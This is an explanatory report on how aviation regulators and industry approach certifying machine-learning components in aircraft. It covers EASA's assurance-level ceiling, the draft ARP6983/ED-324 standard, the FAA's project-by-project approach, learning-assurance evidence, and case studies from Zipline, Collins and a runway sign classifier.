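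Hand-written programs can be non-deterministic too. Zipline's tracking software represents the possible positions of another aircraft as a cloud of particles, which it updates as new sounds arrive. Such methods predate deep learning and usually draw random numbers.

Jon Damush, chief executive of the avionics company uAvionix, told the 2024 conference that "the most non-deterministic thing in the aircraft is a pilot at the controls." This is a fair reply to anyone who demands determinism for its own sake, but it doesn't show that a network could adequately replace a pilot. Because pilots differ, one may notice another's mistake, while a second copy of the same network cannot notice the first copy's mistake.

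### Tasks that rules handle badly

Developers who put learned components on aircraft often use them for perception. At the same conference, Yemaya Bordain of Daedalean argued that non-deterministic AI belonged in the cockpit. Her examples included identifying traffic, spotting birds before a strike, and helping search-and-rescue crews avoid wires. Her company also worked on the visual landing system in EASA's concept paper. Nobody has a formula for recognising such things in an image, so a ban on neural networks would rule out most of these systems.

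Bordain called Daedalean's system a second set of eyes for the pilot. It helps a pilot who can also look outside, whereas Rose's system has to work when nobody aboard can look outside, so the same learned component would need much stronger evidence in his aircraft. Their positions therefore conflict less than they appear to.

Airbus has gone further in trials. Its ATTOL project flew an airliner automatically with cameras instead of the usual radio beams from the runway, using machine learning among other technologies, according to Corporate Jet Investor's *Autonomy takes off... change our world*. The project made 500 flights. Even if every flight had ended in a flawless vision-based landing, the results would establish only that the failure rate was below about 0.6% per landing, at 95% confidence.

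Reliable Robotics' landing system does not need to recognise the runway. The company agreed with the FAA to design it for zero visibility, where an ordinary camera would not help, so the system relies on precise navigation and a terrain database. This works for a runway because engineers can store its position in advance, which they cannot do for another aircraft.

Many other aircraft announce their positions by radio, but Rose's testimony cites a government finding that only 71% of aircraft registered in the United States have a working transmitter. The others must be detected another way, and Reliable Robotics and Zipline have solved this problem differently. *Zipline Reveals Acoustic-Based Detect and Avoid Technology* (Crosby, 2022) gives the range of Zipline's microphones, and the other details come from the companies' own accounts.

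| Sensor | Learned component? | Range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar (Reliable Robotics) | No | 6 or 7 nautical miles, in Rose's example | Too heavy for a small drone, according to Zipline |
| Microphones (Zipline) | Yes | Up to 2 km | Little use against balloons and gliders |
| Cameras | Usually | Less than half that of the microphones, according to Zipline | Cloud |

Radar measures distance and speed directly, so conventional code can handle the remaining processing. In Rose's example, the other aircraft approaches at 400 knots, which gives about a minute's warning. Zipline has less time, because an aircraft closing at 150 knots covers 2 kilometres in 26 seconds, and its sound takes almost six of those seconds to arrive.

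Part of Zipline's system is conventional as well. A sound reaches the eight microphones along the wing at slightly different times, and the delay between any two reveals its direction:

delay = d × sin(a) / c

where d is the distance between the microphones, a the angle of the source from straight ahead, and c the speed of sound. For microphones one metre apart and a source 30 degrees to one side, the delay is about 1.5 milliseconds. The learned models have the harder job of picking out a distant propeller from the rush of air and the drone's own noise. The tracker then estimates where the other aircraft is and where it is going, and the planning software decides whether the drone should continue, turn aside or go home.

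According to Popular Science's *These drones can avoid midair collisions by listening for other aircraft*, Zipline built its collision-avoidance system with data from some 15,000 planned encounters. While waiting for approval, the company ran the system without letting it control the drone and compared its intended manoeuvres with the correct ones. By September 2023, Zipline reported tens of thousands of test encounters and had fully integrated the system. If 30,000 encounters had all gone well, they would support a failure rate of about one in 10,000 per encounter. That could be enough for a drone that rarely meets other aircraft. If it had one dangerous encounter every 1,000 hours, it would fail to avoid another aircraft about once in 10 million hours.

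Whether a task needs machine learning can therefore depend on which sensors the aircraft can carry. A Caravan has room for a radar that lets conventional code avoid other aircraft, but a small drone does not. Other tasks, such as telling a bird from a balloon, are hard to write rules for whatever the sensor. Rose expected in 2023 that aircraft would eventually combine radar, ground surveillance and cameras. He excludes neural networks because of what he thinks he can get certified now, and better standards could change that decision.

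### Learning on the ground, rules in the air

Some developers take a middle course, keeping the learned component off the aircraft but using it during design. NBAA describes developers who use machine learning to inform the design of conventional algorithms, which then make the flight-critical decisions.

Suppose developers train a network in a simulator to hold an aircraft's pitch at many different speeds. When they plot its commands, they find that it moves the elevator further at low speed. Engineers can explain this, because the force on the elevator grows with the square of the airspeed. They can therefore replace the constant K₁ in the pitch formula with

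K₁ = K₀ × (V₀ / V)²

where V is the airspeed and K₀ is the value that works at a reference speed V₀. If V₀ is 140 knots, K₁ roughly doubles at 100 knots. The engineers make this formula a requirement, programmers code it, and testers check it under DO-178C like any other software. The network has done its job and they can discard it.

Often no simple formula will fit the network, but developers could instead approximate it with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. A tree with ten questions on each path has up to 1,024 outcomes, which reviewers could examine one by one. With 20 questions it can have more than a million, too many to review. Another option is a lookup table like the one behind the ACAS Xu prototype, although its designers derived the entries by optimisation instead of learning them from examples. With 20 values for each input, every additional input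 makes the table 20 times larger, so a table cannot handle images.

The simplified version will usually perform worse than the network. A decision tree might match the network's output in 98% of cases, but the remaining 2% could include the unusual situations that the developers wanted machine learning to handle. The engineers also can no longer improve the software just by retraining it. When new data suggest a better rule, they have to write, code and verify it.

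Training mistakes can also survive the conversion. If the simulator exaggerated the elevator's effect at low speed, the network would learn commands that are too weak, and any rule that engineers copied from it would have the same fault. Software that implements the faulty rule correctly could still meet every objective of DO-178C. Engineers therefore need a separate reason to trust each rule, such as the physics behind the formula for K₁ or flight-test measurements. If their only reason is that the network behaved that way, the case for the code's safety still depends on the network's training, even though conventional code is easier to read and test.

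## How critical a function will regulators let a learned component perform?

Reliable Robotics and Wisk chose to keep machine learning out of their aircraft's decisions. Companies that want to use it must stay within regulators' limits. For now, EASA accepts learned components only up to level C, which on an airliner rules out functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The main industry standard, still a draft, sets the same limit for aircraft. The FAA's plan sets no fixed level, but the agency wants to start with functions less critical to safety.

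### EASA's ceiling at level C

EASA set its limits in Issue 02 of the concept paper, in March 2024. For supervised learning, in which developers train a network on examples labelled with the right answers, EASA will at first accept only applications with no level A or B items in the AI/ML constituent, the part of the system that contains the network. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the highest level is D.

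A constituent also includes the conventional software that prepares the network's inputs and processes its outputs. Read literally, the limit covers that software too, so a level A program that checks the network would have to be outside the constituent. Placing it there does not settle whether such a checker could make a more critical function acceptable.

EASA also does not let applicants reduce levels inside a constituent. In conventional design, two independent items that protect against the same failure can sometimes each have a lower level than the function they perform together, so two level C items might perform a level B function. An applicant cannot do this with two networks in one constituent. The restriction is sensible because separately trained networks often make the same mistakes.

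An old Daedalean product plan, whose target dates of 2023 and 2024 have passed, still shows where EASA's ceiling falls in practice. The company planned to certify two systems at level C, one that detects other aircraft and one that guides a pilot to the runway. It would then upgrade to level B so that the system could control the aircraft directly in an emergency landing. EASA's ceiling allows the landing guidance but excludes the emergency landing, although both could use the same camera and even the same network. A pilot using the guidance can look out of the window and reject a bad position estimate, but in an emergency landing the pilot may be unconscious.

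It also excludes a network that replaces the pitch formula in an airliner's fly-by-wire system, where computers turn the pilot's stick movements into elevator commands. A wrong command close to the ground could destroy the aeroplane, so that software is level A.

The ceiling is most restrictive for aircraft with no pilot aboard, whose designers could gain most from learned perception. Removing the pilot can raise the failure class of every function the pilot used to check, so a camera system that needs only level C in a crewed aeroplane may need level A or B in an uncrewed one.

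Under the FAA's 2011 circular, software that could cause a catastrophe in the two lightest classes of aeroplane needs only level C. A regulator that capped learned components by software level would therefore need other grounds to keep one out of such a function, even though the component's failure could kill everyone aboard.

This guidance is not law. EASA states in the concept paper that applicants can use it until formal rules or means of compliance are available, but that following it does not guarantee final approval. The safety rule for large aeroplanes bans no technology, so an applicant could in theory argue for a level B network. However, the applicant would need approval from EASA, which has announced that it will not yet accept such applications. EASA could also raise the ceiling without changing the law.

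### AI levels measure authority, not danger

EASA's second scale describes how a person and a system divide the work. At Level 1, the person makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions, but the person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, either with someone monitoring it remotely or with nobody involved. The table applies the scale to a hypothetical flight with a thunderstorm ahead.

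| AI level | Division of work | What happens at the thunderstorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system adds to what the person perceives | The display highlights the most violent part of the storm |
| 1B | The system helps the person choose | The system suggests three detours, and the pilot picks one and flies it |
| 2A | The system helps with the person's task and can act under oversight | The pilot asks for a detour to the north, and the system plans and flies it |
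| 2B | The person and the system work towards a shared goal | They weigh fuel against turbulence together, and the system can change the route |
| 3A | The system decides and acts, and a person can step in | The aircraft takes a detour, and someone on the ground responds to any alert |
| 3B | The system decides and acts alone | The aircraft takes a detour with nobody supervising |

By September 2026, EASA (2026) had added a Level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information but have no direct user and no link to a decision.

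The development assurance level depends on how much harm a failure could do, so it can be high for a component with little authority and low for one with a lot. A network that only estimates the aircraft's attitude and shows it to the pilot makes no decisions, which puts it at Level 1A. In cloud, however, a convincing but wrong attitude display can lead the pilot to crash, so the function could require assurance level A. A network that adjusts the cabin temperature by itself would be at Level 3B, although its failure might cause only discomfort. Issue 02 offers no route to approval for either, because the attitude display is too critical and the temperature controller has more authority than the guidance covers.

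The two scales affect each other. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 removes a person who might have caught a mistake, which can make the same failure more dangerous. Guidance for Level 3 therefore doesn't help an applicant much unless regulators also raise the limit on criticality. EASA also expects Level 3 to raise new questions about accountability. It considers accountability unchanged at Levels 1 and 2, where the person stays responsible for the operation.

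### From guidance to European rules

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements apply to aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the regulation governing EASA's work so that they inform aviation's own rules.

EASA is doing this under rulemaking task RMT.0742. In its terms of reference, EASA bases the work on Issue 02 of the concept paper. The agency plans to write a general framework first, then the accompanying means of compliance and guidance, and finally the necessary rule changes for particular areas of aviation.

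The first draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the AI Act. It covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and supervised and unsupervised learning, according to a copy of the announcement in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA intends to extend the framework later to other techniques, including reinforcement learning and generative AI.

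Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet issued its responses by 10 September. EASA had also not yet released a second proposal, planned for 2026, that will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Until EASA completes these steps, applicants have to rely on the concept paper and on agreements with the agency for each project.

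The proposed rules still limit how critical AI systems can be. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as describing a framework that initially sets this limit and prevents adaptive learning, which continues in service. EASA's short summary of the proposal doesn't specify a criticality level, so the limit could differ from the one in Issue 02.

### What Proposed Issue 03 changes

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also covers Level 3, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. Reinforcement learning is particularly relevant to flight control because a simulator can reward a network for holding the right pitch without anyone labelling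 the correct elevator command.

EASA did not state in its announcement whether it still excludes levels A and B. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the draft's opening chapters, mentions no change to the exclusion. This is weak evidence that the exclusion remains, since a short summary could easily omit a change. Issue 02 is still the clearest statement of EASA's position.

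The blog post describes a proposed relaxation called net safety benefit, under which a system that makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level reduced by one. A dedicated EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and the level could not fall below a set floor. If EASA kept its ceiling at level C but applied the reduction first, some functions that now need level B could become eligible for learned components.

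An emergency landing system shows how the argument might work. Suppose the only pilot of an aeroplane becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours, and the system then lands safely 99 times out of 100. Suppose also that it sometimes takes over when it should not, and causes an accident this way at a rate of s per flight hour. It makes flying safer overall if

s < 0.99 × 10⁻⁶

If s is 10⁻⁷, the system prevents about ten accidents for every one it causes, and at 10⁻⁵ the ratio is reversed. The applicant would need about three million hours without a wrongful takeover to show, with 95% confidence, that the system prevents more accidents than it causes. Even then, EASA might classify a wrongful takeover as catastrophic, which would rule out the reduction.

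The FAA used similar reasoning when it relaxed its requirements for light aeroplanes. That reasoning is easier to apply to a new safety system than to a network that replaces an autopilot, because the autopilot already works well.

### The joint industry standard

ARP6983/ED-324 is a standard from a joint committee that SAE and EUROCAE formed in 2019, with members from industry, universities and the regulators. Its first issue covers frozen models and supervised learning, up to level C, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting in August 2025. Applicants still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment calls for a level above C.

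The draft standard is slightly more permissive than EASA for ground-based air traffic control systems. These systems have their own software assurance scales, including SWAL, on which level 1 is the strictest. EASA excludes learned components from levels 1 and 2, while the draft excludes them only from level 1. A developer could therefore build a SWAL 2 tool that follows the draft but that EASA would not accept.

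The committee also treats a deployed model as software when deciding whether its mistakes are random failures or development errors. Software is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and only the supporting hardware, such as sensors and processors, counts as a source of random failures. But the committee also describes safety in machine learning in terms of performance thresholds and accepted errors, so a model can count as correct while getting a known fraction of images wrong, as long as that fraction is within its requirement. This fits the FAA's definitions of failure and error, but the safety assessment still has to account for the remaining mistakes.

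The standard has taken longer than planned. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August. The committee scheduled a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication for June. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE plans to follow it by the end of June 2027 with supporting information, use cases and a study of what reinforcement learning would require. A second issue of the standard will cover more learning techniques.

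Publication alone would not oblige regulators to accept the standard. The FAA and EASA recognised DO-178C through their own documents, and they would have to do something similar for this standard or agree to its use in individual projects.

### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing policy and creates no new requirements for applicants. It distinguishes frozen models ("learned" AI) from models that keep learning in service ("learning" AI), which the FAA considers to need a different approach to assurance. The agency wants to begin with low-risk applications and use the experience to develop methods for more critical ones.

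In the meantime, the FAA can handle each project through issue papers. An issue paper records a certification question that existing guidance does not settle, the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and the resolution. For a learned component, it might specify the evidence the applicant will provide instead of traceability from requirements to code. This lets the FAA tailor its demands to the function, but issue papers are usually not public, so other companies may learn little from an agreement that took years to reach.

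At an industry panel covered in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Wes Ryan, who spent 20 years at the FAA before joining Northrop Grumman, said the agency wants industry to help teach it through incremental certification. Collins Aerospace worked with the FAA for over a year on a modest component that calculates the best cruise altitude, chosen mainly to test the certification process. Jon Damush of uAvionix said the regulations repeatedly use the phrase "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator", which lets applicants propose a new technology if they can show it is safe.

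That flexibility could in principle extend to a level B or even a level A function. But the applicant would have to provide evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce for a complex network, so the lack of an upper limit on criticality may make little difference for some time.

Another panellist, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation, said only three functions in its autonomy system use machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. He suggested that developers might one day update trained models periodically without repeating the full certification. This would be a middle option between freezing a model permanently and letting it learn in service, but regulators and industry would still have to agree on how to check each update.

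The table shows the position in October 2026.

| Document | Date | Status | Highest level for a learned component in an aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance, not binding | C, or D for unsupervised learning |
| FAA roadmap | 2024 | Plan, not binding | No fixed level |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Draft rules, comments closed | Initial limit, no level in EASA's summary |
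| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft guidance, comments closed | No change announced |
| ARP6983/ED-324, first issue | Target of December 2026 | Draft standard | C |

### Why stop at level C?

EASA gives two reasons for its ceiling. The guidance has seen little use in operation, and there is not yet an accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels, such as those on bounding the generalisation gap. The limit for unsupervised learning is lower because the methods are even less mature.

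SAE International and EUROCAE present their limit more as a general precaution to protect the finished product against the uncertainties of any new technology. The committee excludes learning in operation for the same reason. The FAA's incremental approach rests on a similar view, that regulators should learn from specific, low-risk cases before they write general rules.

All three positions leave room for more critical uses later. They are based on a lack of evidence and experience, and do not depend on the belief that a neural network could never be safe enough for flight control.

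Regulators have a reason to set a lower ceiling for learned components than for conventional software, which can reach level A. At the higher levels they rely on how people specified, wrote and reviewed the software, and those activities have no established equivalent for a network's weights. Kyle Ford of Collins argued on the panel that certification should judge a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. A ceiling for learned components alone seems to break this principle, but regulators cannot judge software by behaviour alone.

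Level C also seems a reasonable place to stop because of how long testing takes, although none of the three bodies gives this reason. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft could show in five weeks that a component meets the failure limit for a major condition, but it would need ten years for a hazardous one. An applicant could therefore check the claims of learning assurance against results in service up to level C, but above that level regulators would have to trust the development process much more.

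This makes it harder to raise the limit through operating experience. Service at level C can show whether a network's error rate matches its developers' prediction, which would be useful evidence about their methods. It provides much less evidence about mistakes that occur once in ten million hours. mefby reports that Proposed Issue 03 allows "shadow operations", in which a system gathers real-world data before anyone relies on it. Developers could then safely gain experience with more critical functions, but they would still need a very large number of hours.

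### Approvals so far

Predictions of the first approval have repeatedly been too early. Daedalean aimed for 2023. In *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, Dubois (2024) reported that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, expected a framework to be in place for certifying a Level 1 system in 2025. In the undated *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois reported that the likely first applications were a system that warns the crew of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection, both within 12 months.

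In October 2025, the American pilots' association AOPA reported that no safety-critical AI technology had yet been certified for civil aviation. Daedalean's traffic detection system was then going through certification with both the FAA and EASA. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, said that no practical test of the new concepts had begun before the company's project.

Ford said of the cruise-altitude component that Collins had "proved it could be done", but the component may not count as safety-critical, because a poor choice of altitude would normally just waste fuel. Even if the FAA has approved it, that approval is weak evidence of how the agency would treat a network that a pilot relies on to avoid a collision.

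Regulators do not appear to have approved any safety-critical learned component by autumn 2026. When EASA described its work on AI to Asian and Pacific regulators that September, it listed guidance, draft rules and research, but no certified product. It said the industry was still exploring AI that assists aircrew.

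## What evidence must an applicant give for a learned component?

Even at level C or below, an applicant must show that the learned component is fit for its job. DO-178C offers little help because it is designed for programs that people write from requirements. EASA addresses this with learning assurance, a planned set of activities in which developers find and correct errors in the data and training, and show that the component performs well enough on inputs that were not in its training data.

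Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds another V for the learning, which makes a W. The first V runs from requirements and data down to a trained model, then up through tests of that model. The second runs down to the version installed on the aircraft's computer, then up through tests on that computer. The draft standard ARP6983/ED-324 uses the same shape. Ordinary development assurance still applies to the rest of the system.

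### Requirements and data

For a runway camera, the developers first write down what the learned component must do, such as report the aircraft's position to within 5 metres. EASA also wants requirements for recognising images from outside the operational design domain (ODD) and for recording data in flight. The developers then define the ODD, which includes conditions that a pilot would name, such as visibility, and others that matter only to a camera, such as contrast and blur from vibration. The ODD can be narrower than the conditions in which the aircraft flies. For a few conditions it can be wider, because training on slightly worse images may improve performance near the limit.

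Specialists review the operational design domain (ODD) to catch missing conditions. If they all overlook standing water on the runway, neither the training data nor the test data will include pictures of wet runways, and the component may still pass every later step.

Some requirements appear only during development. Suppose the developers shrink each image to 500 pixels across to save computing time. With a 60-degree field of view, a runway 45 metres wide and 3 kilometres away then spans only six or seven pixels. No higher-level requirement led to that choice, so EASA has the developers report it to the people who assess the system's safety.

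The applicant must also document three datasets. Developers fit the network's weights to the training set, compare candidate versions on the validation set, and measure the chosen network on the test set. They record where the data in each set came from, who labelled them and what happened to them afterwards. Checks on the data should catch wrong labels, corrupted files and differences between the cameras used in development and in service. Some errors are hard to catch this way. If the survey equipment that supplies the "true" positions is always half a metre off, the network will learn the same offset, and its answers will count as correct on the test set.

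The test set must also be independent of the other two. For safety-related applications, EASA wants no data point in common, although it may tolerate some overlap when the criticality is low. Video needs stricter separation than having no images in common. If developers randomly assign 80% of the frames from each approach to training, 96% of the test frames will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, a nearly identical picture taken a tenth of a second earlier or later. Developers can avoid this by assigning whole approaches, or preferably whole airports, to one set or another.

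### When is a dataset complete?

The most important data objective is DM-07, under which applicants verify that their data are complete and representative. A complete dataset covers all parts of the ODD, and a representative one contains each condition about as often as it occurs in service. One suggested check for completeness divides the ODD into boxes and counts the data points in each. This works for a few numerical inputs, but ten conditions with five ranges each already produce about 9.8 million boxes.

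The two properties conflict. Suppose a low sun occurs on one approach in 1,000, and the network fails on 10% of those approaches and 0.1% of the others. A representative test set of 10,000 approaches contains only about ten with a low sun, too few to measure the 10% failure rate. If the developers raise the share of such approaches to one in ten, they can measure that rate well, but the overall failure rate in the test rises from 0.11% to 1.09%. To estimate the overall rate in service, they have to weight the results by how often each condition occurs there, which requires reliable weather and traffic data.

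EASA concedes that such information is one of the main difficulties. It expects applicants to assess completeness case by case, using several tools and a lot of expert judgement. Standard statistical tests can compare the distribution of altitude or image brightness with the expected one, but nobody can list all the backgrounds that might appear in a picture. AVSI, an aerospace industry research group, ran a project that ended in 2020 to find out how to determine whether training data are correct and complete. On the panel that Evans covered, Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation called it hard to prove that the data represent the weather, lighting and geometry an aircraft will meet, but manageable "with rigor and documentation".

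### Training and testing the model

Training produces the model and a record of how the developers obtained it, including the settings, training curves and validation scores. Applicants must show that they can reproduce the process. Under objective LM-11 they also analyse how much the result changes if they replace some of the data, add labelling errors or start from different random weights. If two runs on almost the same data give networks that behave very differently, the developers have little reason to trust either. Consistent results do not rule out a mistake in the data, because every run will repeat it.

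Many developers adapt a network that someone else trained on a large collection of everyday pictures. EASA allows this but wants developers to do an impact assessment first and to deactivate functions they do not use. An applicant who installs an off-the-shelf model can rely on the supplier's documentation for several training objectives. If the documentation is inadequate, the applicant has to meet those objectives directly, which may be impossible without the supplier's data.

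The developers then run the finished model on the test set. EASA warns that if they change the model because of the result, they may need a new test set. Suppose they try 20 versions on the same 1,000 images, and each has a true error rate of 1%. If the versions' errors are independent, the best one will typically make about five mistakes instead of ten, so the team would unintentionally report about half the true error rate.

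Several objectives go beyond the test score:

| Objective | What the applicant shows | Where the method falls short |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | A numerical limit on how much worse the model may do on new data | Limits are often too loose for large networks without an unreasonable amount of training data |
| LM-12 | Small disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not upset the output anywhere in the ODD | Tests sample the ODD, and proofs usually cover small parts of it |
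| LM-13 | The model copes with snow or fog, with inputs outside the ODD, and with inputs chosen to fool it | EASA finds formal methods promising but so far limited to local evaluations |
| LM-16 | The tests are complete and cover all pairs of ODD conditions | Pairs can miss failures that need three conditions at once |

Under EASA's objective LM-04, applicants supply the margin that the safety assessment allows for worse performance on new data. For now, EASA suggests that they derive this margin from a large separate test set. Under LM-14, they then verify it on test data. If they use the same data for both steps, the verification checks almost nothing.

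Like structural coverage, the pairs rule in LM-16 measures how thorough the tests are. But it covers conditions outside the aircraft and does not examine the network's internal logic. A camera could also pass tests of low sun with haze, haze with worn markings, and low sun with worn markings, yet fail when all three conditions occur together.

### From the trained model to the aircraft

When developers convert the model for the aircraft's computer, the applicant identifies each change and shows that it has not harmed the properties that matter. EASA expects this to require special methods such as formal verification. The programmers then write the software under DO-178C as usual. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, under the draft standard developers can confirm only after integration that the installed model matches the trained one, because no single piece of hardware or software contains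 all of the model's behaviour.

The applicant repeats the performance, stability and robustness tests on the installed model. EASA wants tests both on the target computer and with the real sensors connected. These tests can reveal that the network takes too long to process a frame, or that the installed lens distorts the edges of the picture. They can still miss faults if the laboratory feeds stored pictures into the computer and never tests the camera in cold or vibration. EASA also acknowledges that guidance is missing for graphics processors, whose many parallel units can delay one another in ways existing hardware guidance does not cover. An applicant can avoid this problem by using a programmable or custom chip, but the network will be smaller or slower.

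In service, the aircraft records data so that the manufacturer can monitor the component's performance and investigators can reconstruct an accident. The monitoring is mainly meant to detect drift, a gradual change in the world that makes the training data out of date. For example, airports might replace their runway lights with brighter ones. The airline can find errors by comparing the camera's estimates with precise satellite positions, but serious errors may be too rare to show a trend. Suppose 100 aircraft each make five landings a day, and dangerous errors rise from one in 100,000 landings to three. The fleet would then have five or six such errors a year instead of about two, and it could take a year to be confident that the rate had changed. A rise in small errors would probably be visible much sooner.

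A frozen model cannot adapt by itself, so developers have to retrain it and repeat the affected steps. EASA also has applicants repeat some steps when the model stays the same but its surroundings change. A camera system approved for one airport may need new data and tests before it can guide aircraft into another.

### The cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace has put the clearest example of such evidence before the FAA, for a component called Recommended Cruise Level that suggests a cruise altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can calculate the best altitude but needs a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. The function is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that this low criticality let Collins and the FAA work out the new kinds of evidence without exposing flights to much risk.

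Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design and ODD, the origin and preparation of the data, the training procedure with its tools and settings, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA reviewed the paper within its existing certification process and agreed with Collins on how such evidence could satisfy the rules. It recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, which applies to several of its technical standard orders, the minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its requirements on the grounds that the network was one small part of a larger system.

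The project showed that the FAA and an applicant can agree on a method for a level D network, but agreeing on a method is not the same as approving a product. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, do not report the network's size or test results, so outsiders can judge the procedure better than the network.

The task was also unusually favourable because a conventional algorithm already gives the right answer, so developers can use it to label as many examples as they like. If the algorithm takes one second per case, 1,000 computers can label about 86 million cases a day. Networks trained to reproduce such an algorithm are known as surrogate models, and EASA makes an exception for them by allowing test data that come entirely from an accurate conventional model. Developers of a runway camera have no such model, so their test data have to come largely from real flights.

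### Two networks that read airport signs

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) attempted the harder combination of images and level C. Their system finds and reads airport signs through a forward-facing camera. It would be level D if it only showed the signs to the pilot. It would be level C, the study's target, if it warned the crew or braked automatically before the aircraft crossed a holding position without permission. A version that autonomously guided a taxiing aircraft would be level B or A.

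The team used two deliberately different networks, developed by different people. One has a 19-layer core, runs in MATLAB and was trained on images from the flight simulator FlightGear. The other has a 50-layer core, runs in Python and was trained on images from another simulator, X-Plane. Each network draws a box around the sign and identifies its type, and a conventional monitor compares the results. If the types differ or the boxes overlap too little, the monitor marks the output as invalid.

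The monitor measures overlap as

overlap score = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

A score of 1 means that the boxes are identical. The average was 0.66, and the team set the limit at 0.32 so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time. Two boxes of equal size that are offset by half their width score one third, so they still pass. The availability target is sensible for usefulness, but safety depends on how often the networks agree on a wrong answer, which the study does not measure.

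The 552 images in the study's traceability matrix are too few to cover every combination of conditions in the requirements. The requirements list three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day, and divide the camera's distance, height and sideways offset into three ranges each. That makes 1,296 combinations, so at least 57% of them have no image in the matrix. There are only 166 pairs of conditions, which 552 well-chosen images could easily cover. The matrix is useful for spotting gaps. For example, its four weather categories contain 480 images in total, so 72 of the 552 apparently have no weather label.

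The second network scored an average precision of 100% on its test data. Even if it had made no mistakes on 552 independent images, that would show, at 95% confidence, only that it errs on fewer than about one image in 180. All the images were also simulated, whereas EASA would ideally have applicants collect real-world test data.

Dmitriev and colleagues then went through 23 objectives that first apply at level C. They met 14 directly and covered four by testing the models instead of the final installed code. For the other five, they relied on the architecture, which has two different networks and a monitor, instead of direct evidence. These five include tracing the design to the requirements and measuring structural coverage, which the team considers infeasible or meaningless for a network.

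Whether that is acceptable depends on how independent the networks are. They receive pictures from the same camera, so glare or a dirty lens would affect both. The argument also treats each network as level D and the pair as level C. If both networks belonged to the same constituent, this would conflict with EASA's ban on reducing levels inside a constituent. The study is useful for identifying where an applicant would need the regulator's agreement, but it falls well short of an approval.

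### Should the evidence concern the process or the product?

Regulators and industry disagree about how much weight to give the development process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasises the process over evaluation of the model that will fly. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each and show that the deployed system meets them. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

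| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement for a runway camera |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output in the data | The estimate is within 5 metres on 99.9% of test images |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD, and what it does outside | In fog too thick for the ODD, the system reports no position |
| Expected error | The statistical error when the model predicts | The average error on new approaches is below 1 metre |
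| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | The stated range contains the true position 99% of the time |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | One brightness step on every pixel moves the estimate by at most 10 centimetres |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | The data include every permitted approach angle in every permitted level of light |

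The case for this approach is that passengers depend on how the finished model behaves, however carefully its developers worked. Two teams could follow the same procedure and produce networks that make different mistakes. Reviewers can read conventional code but can't interpret a network's weights, so a record of careful training is less direct evidence than a record of careful programming.

SAE International and EUROCAE argue that a controlled process can limit development errors and unintended behaviour. The process has stricter requirements where the possible harm is greater, and it leaves the established system, software and hardware standards in place. Process evidence can reveal problems that a test score does not show. For example, it can reveal that neighbouring video frames went into both the training and test sets, in which case an excellent score is weak evidence of how the component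 will perform on new data.

Evidence about how a component was developed and evidence of how it performs depend on each other. A measured error rate is only as reliable as the test data, so an applicant has to describe how those data were collected and labelled before anyone can trust the measurement. The FAA's list includes data completeness, and the draft standard includes performance thresholds. The package that Collins gave the FAA contained both descriptions of the training process and test results.

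The dispute is more serious when the evidence conflicts. An off-the-shelf network might score very well even though its supplier will not disclose the training data. Another might have perfect records but respond too strongly to small changes in brightness. The measurements give a clear reason to reject the second network. The first is harder to judge, because good scores may be enough for a level D adviser but provide little evidence about the rare failures that matter at higher levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the American and European authorities keep asking for different evidence, applicants may have to do the work twice, at a cost that could keep some systems off the market.

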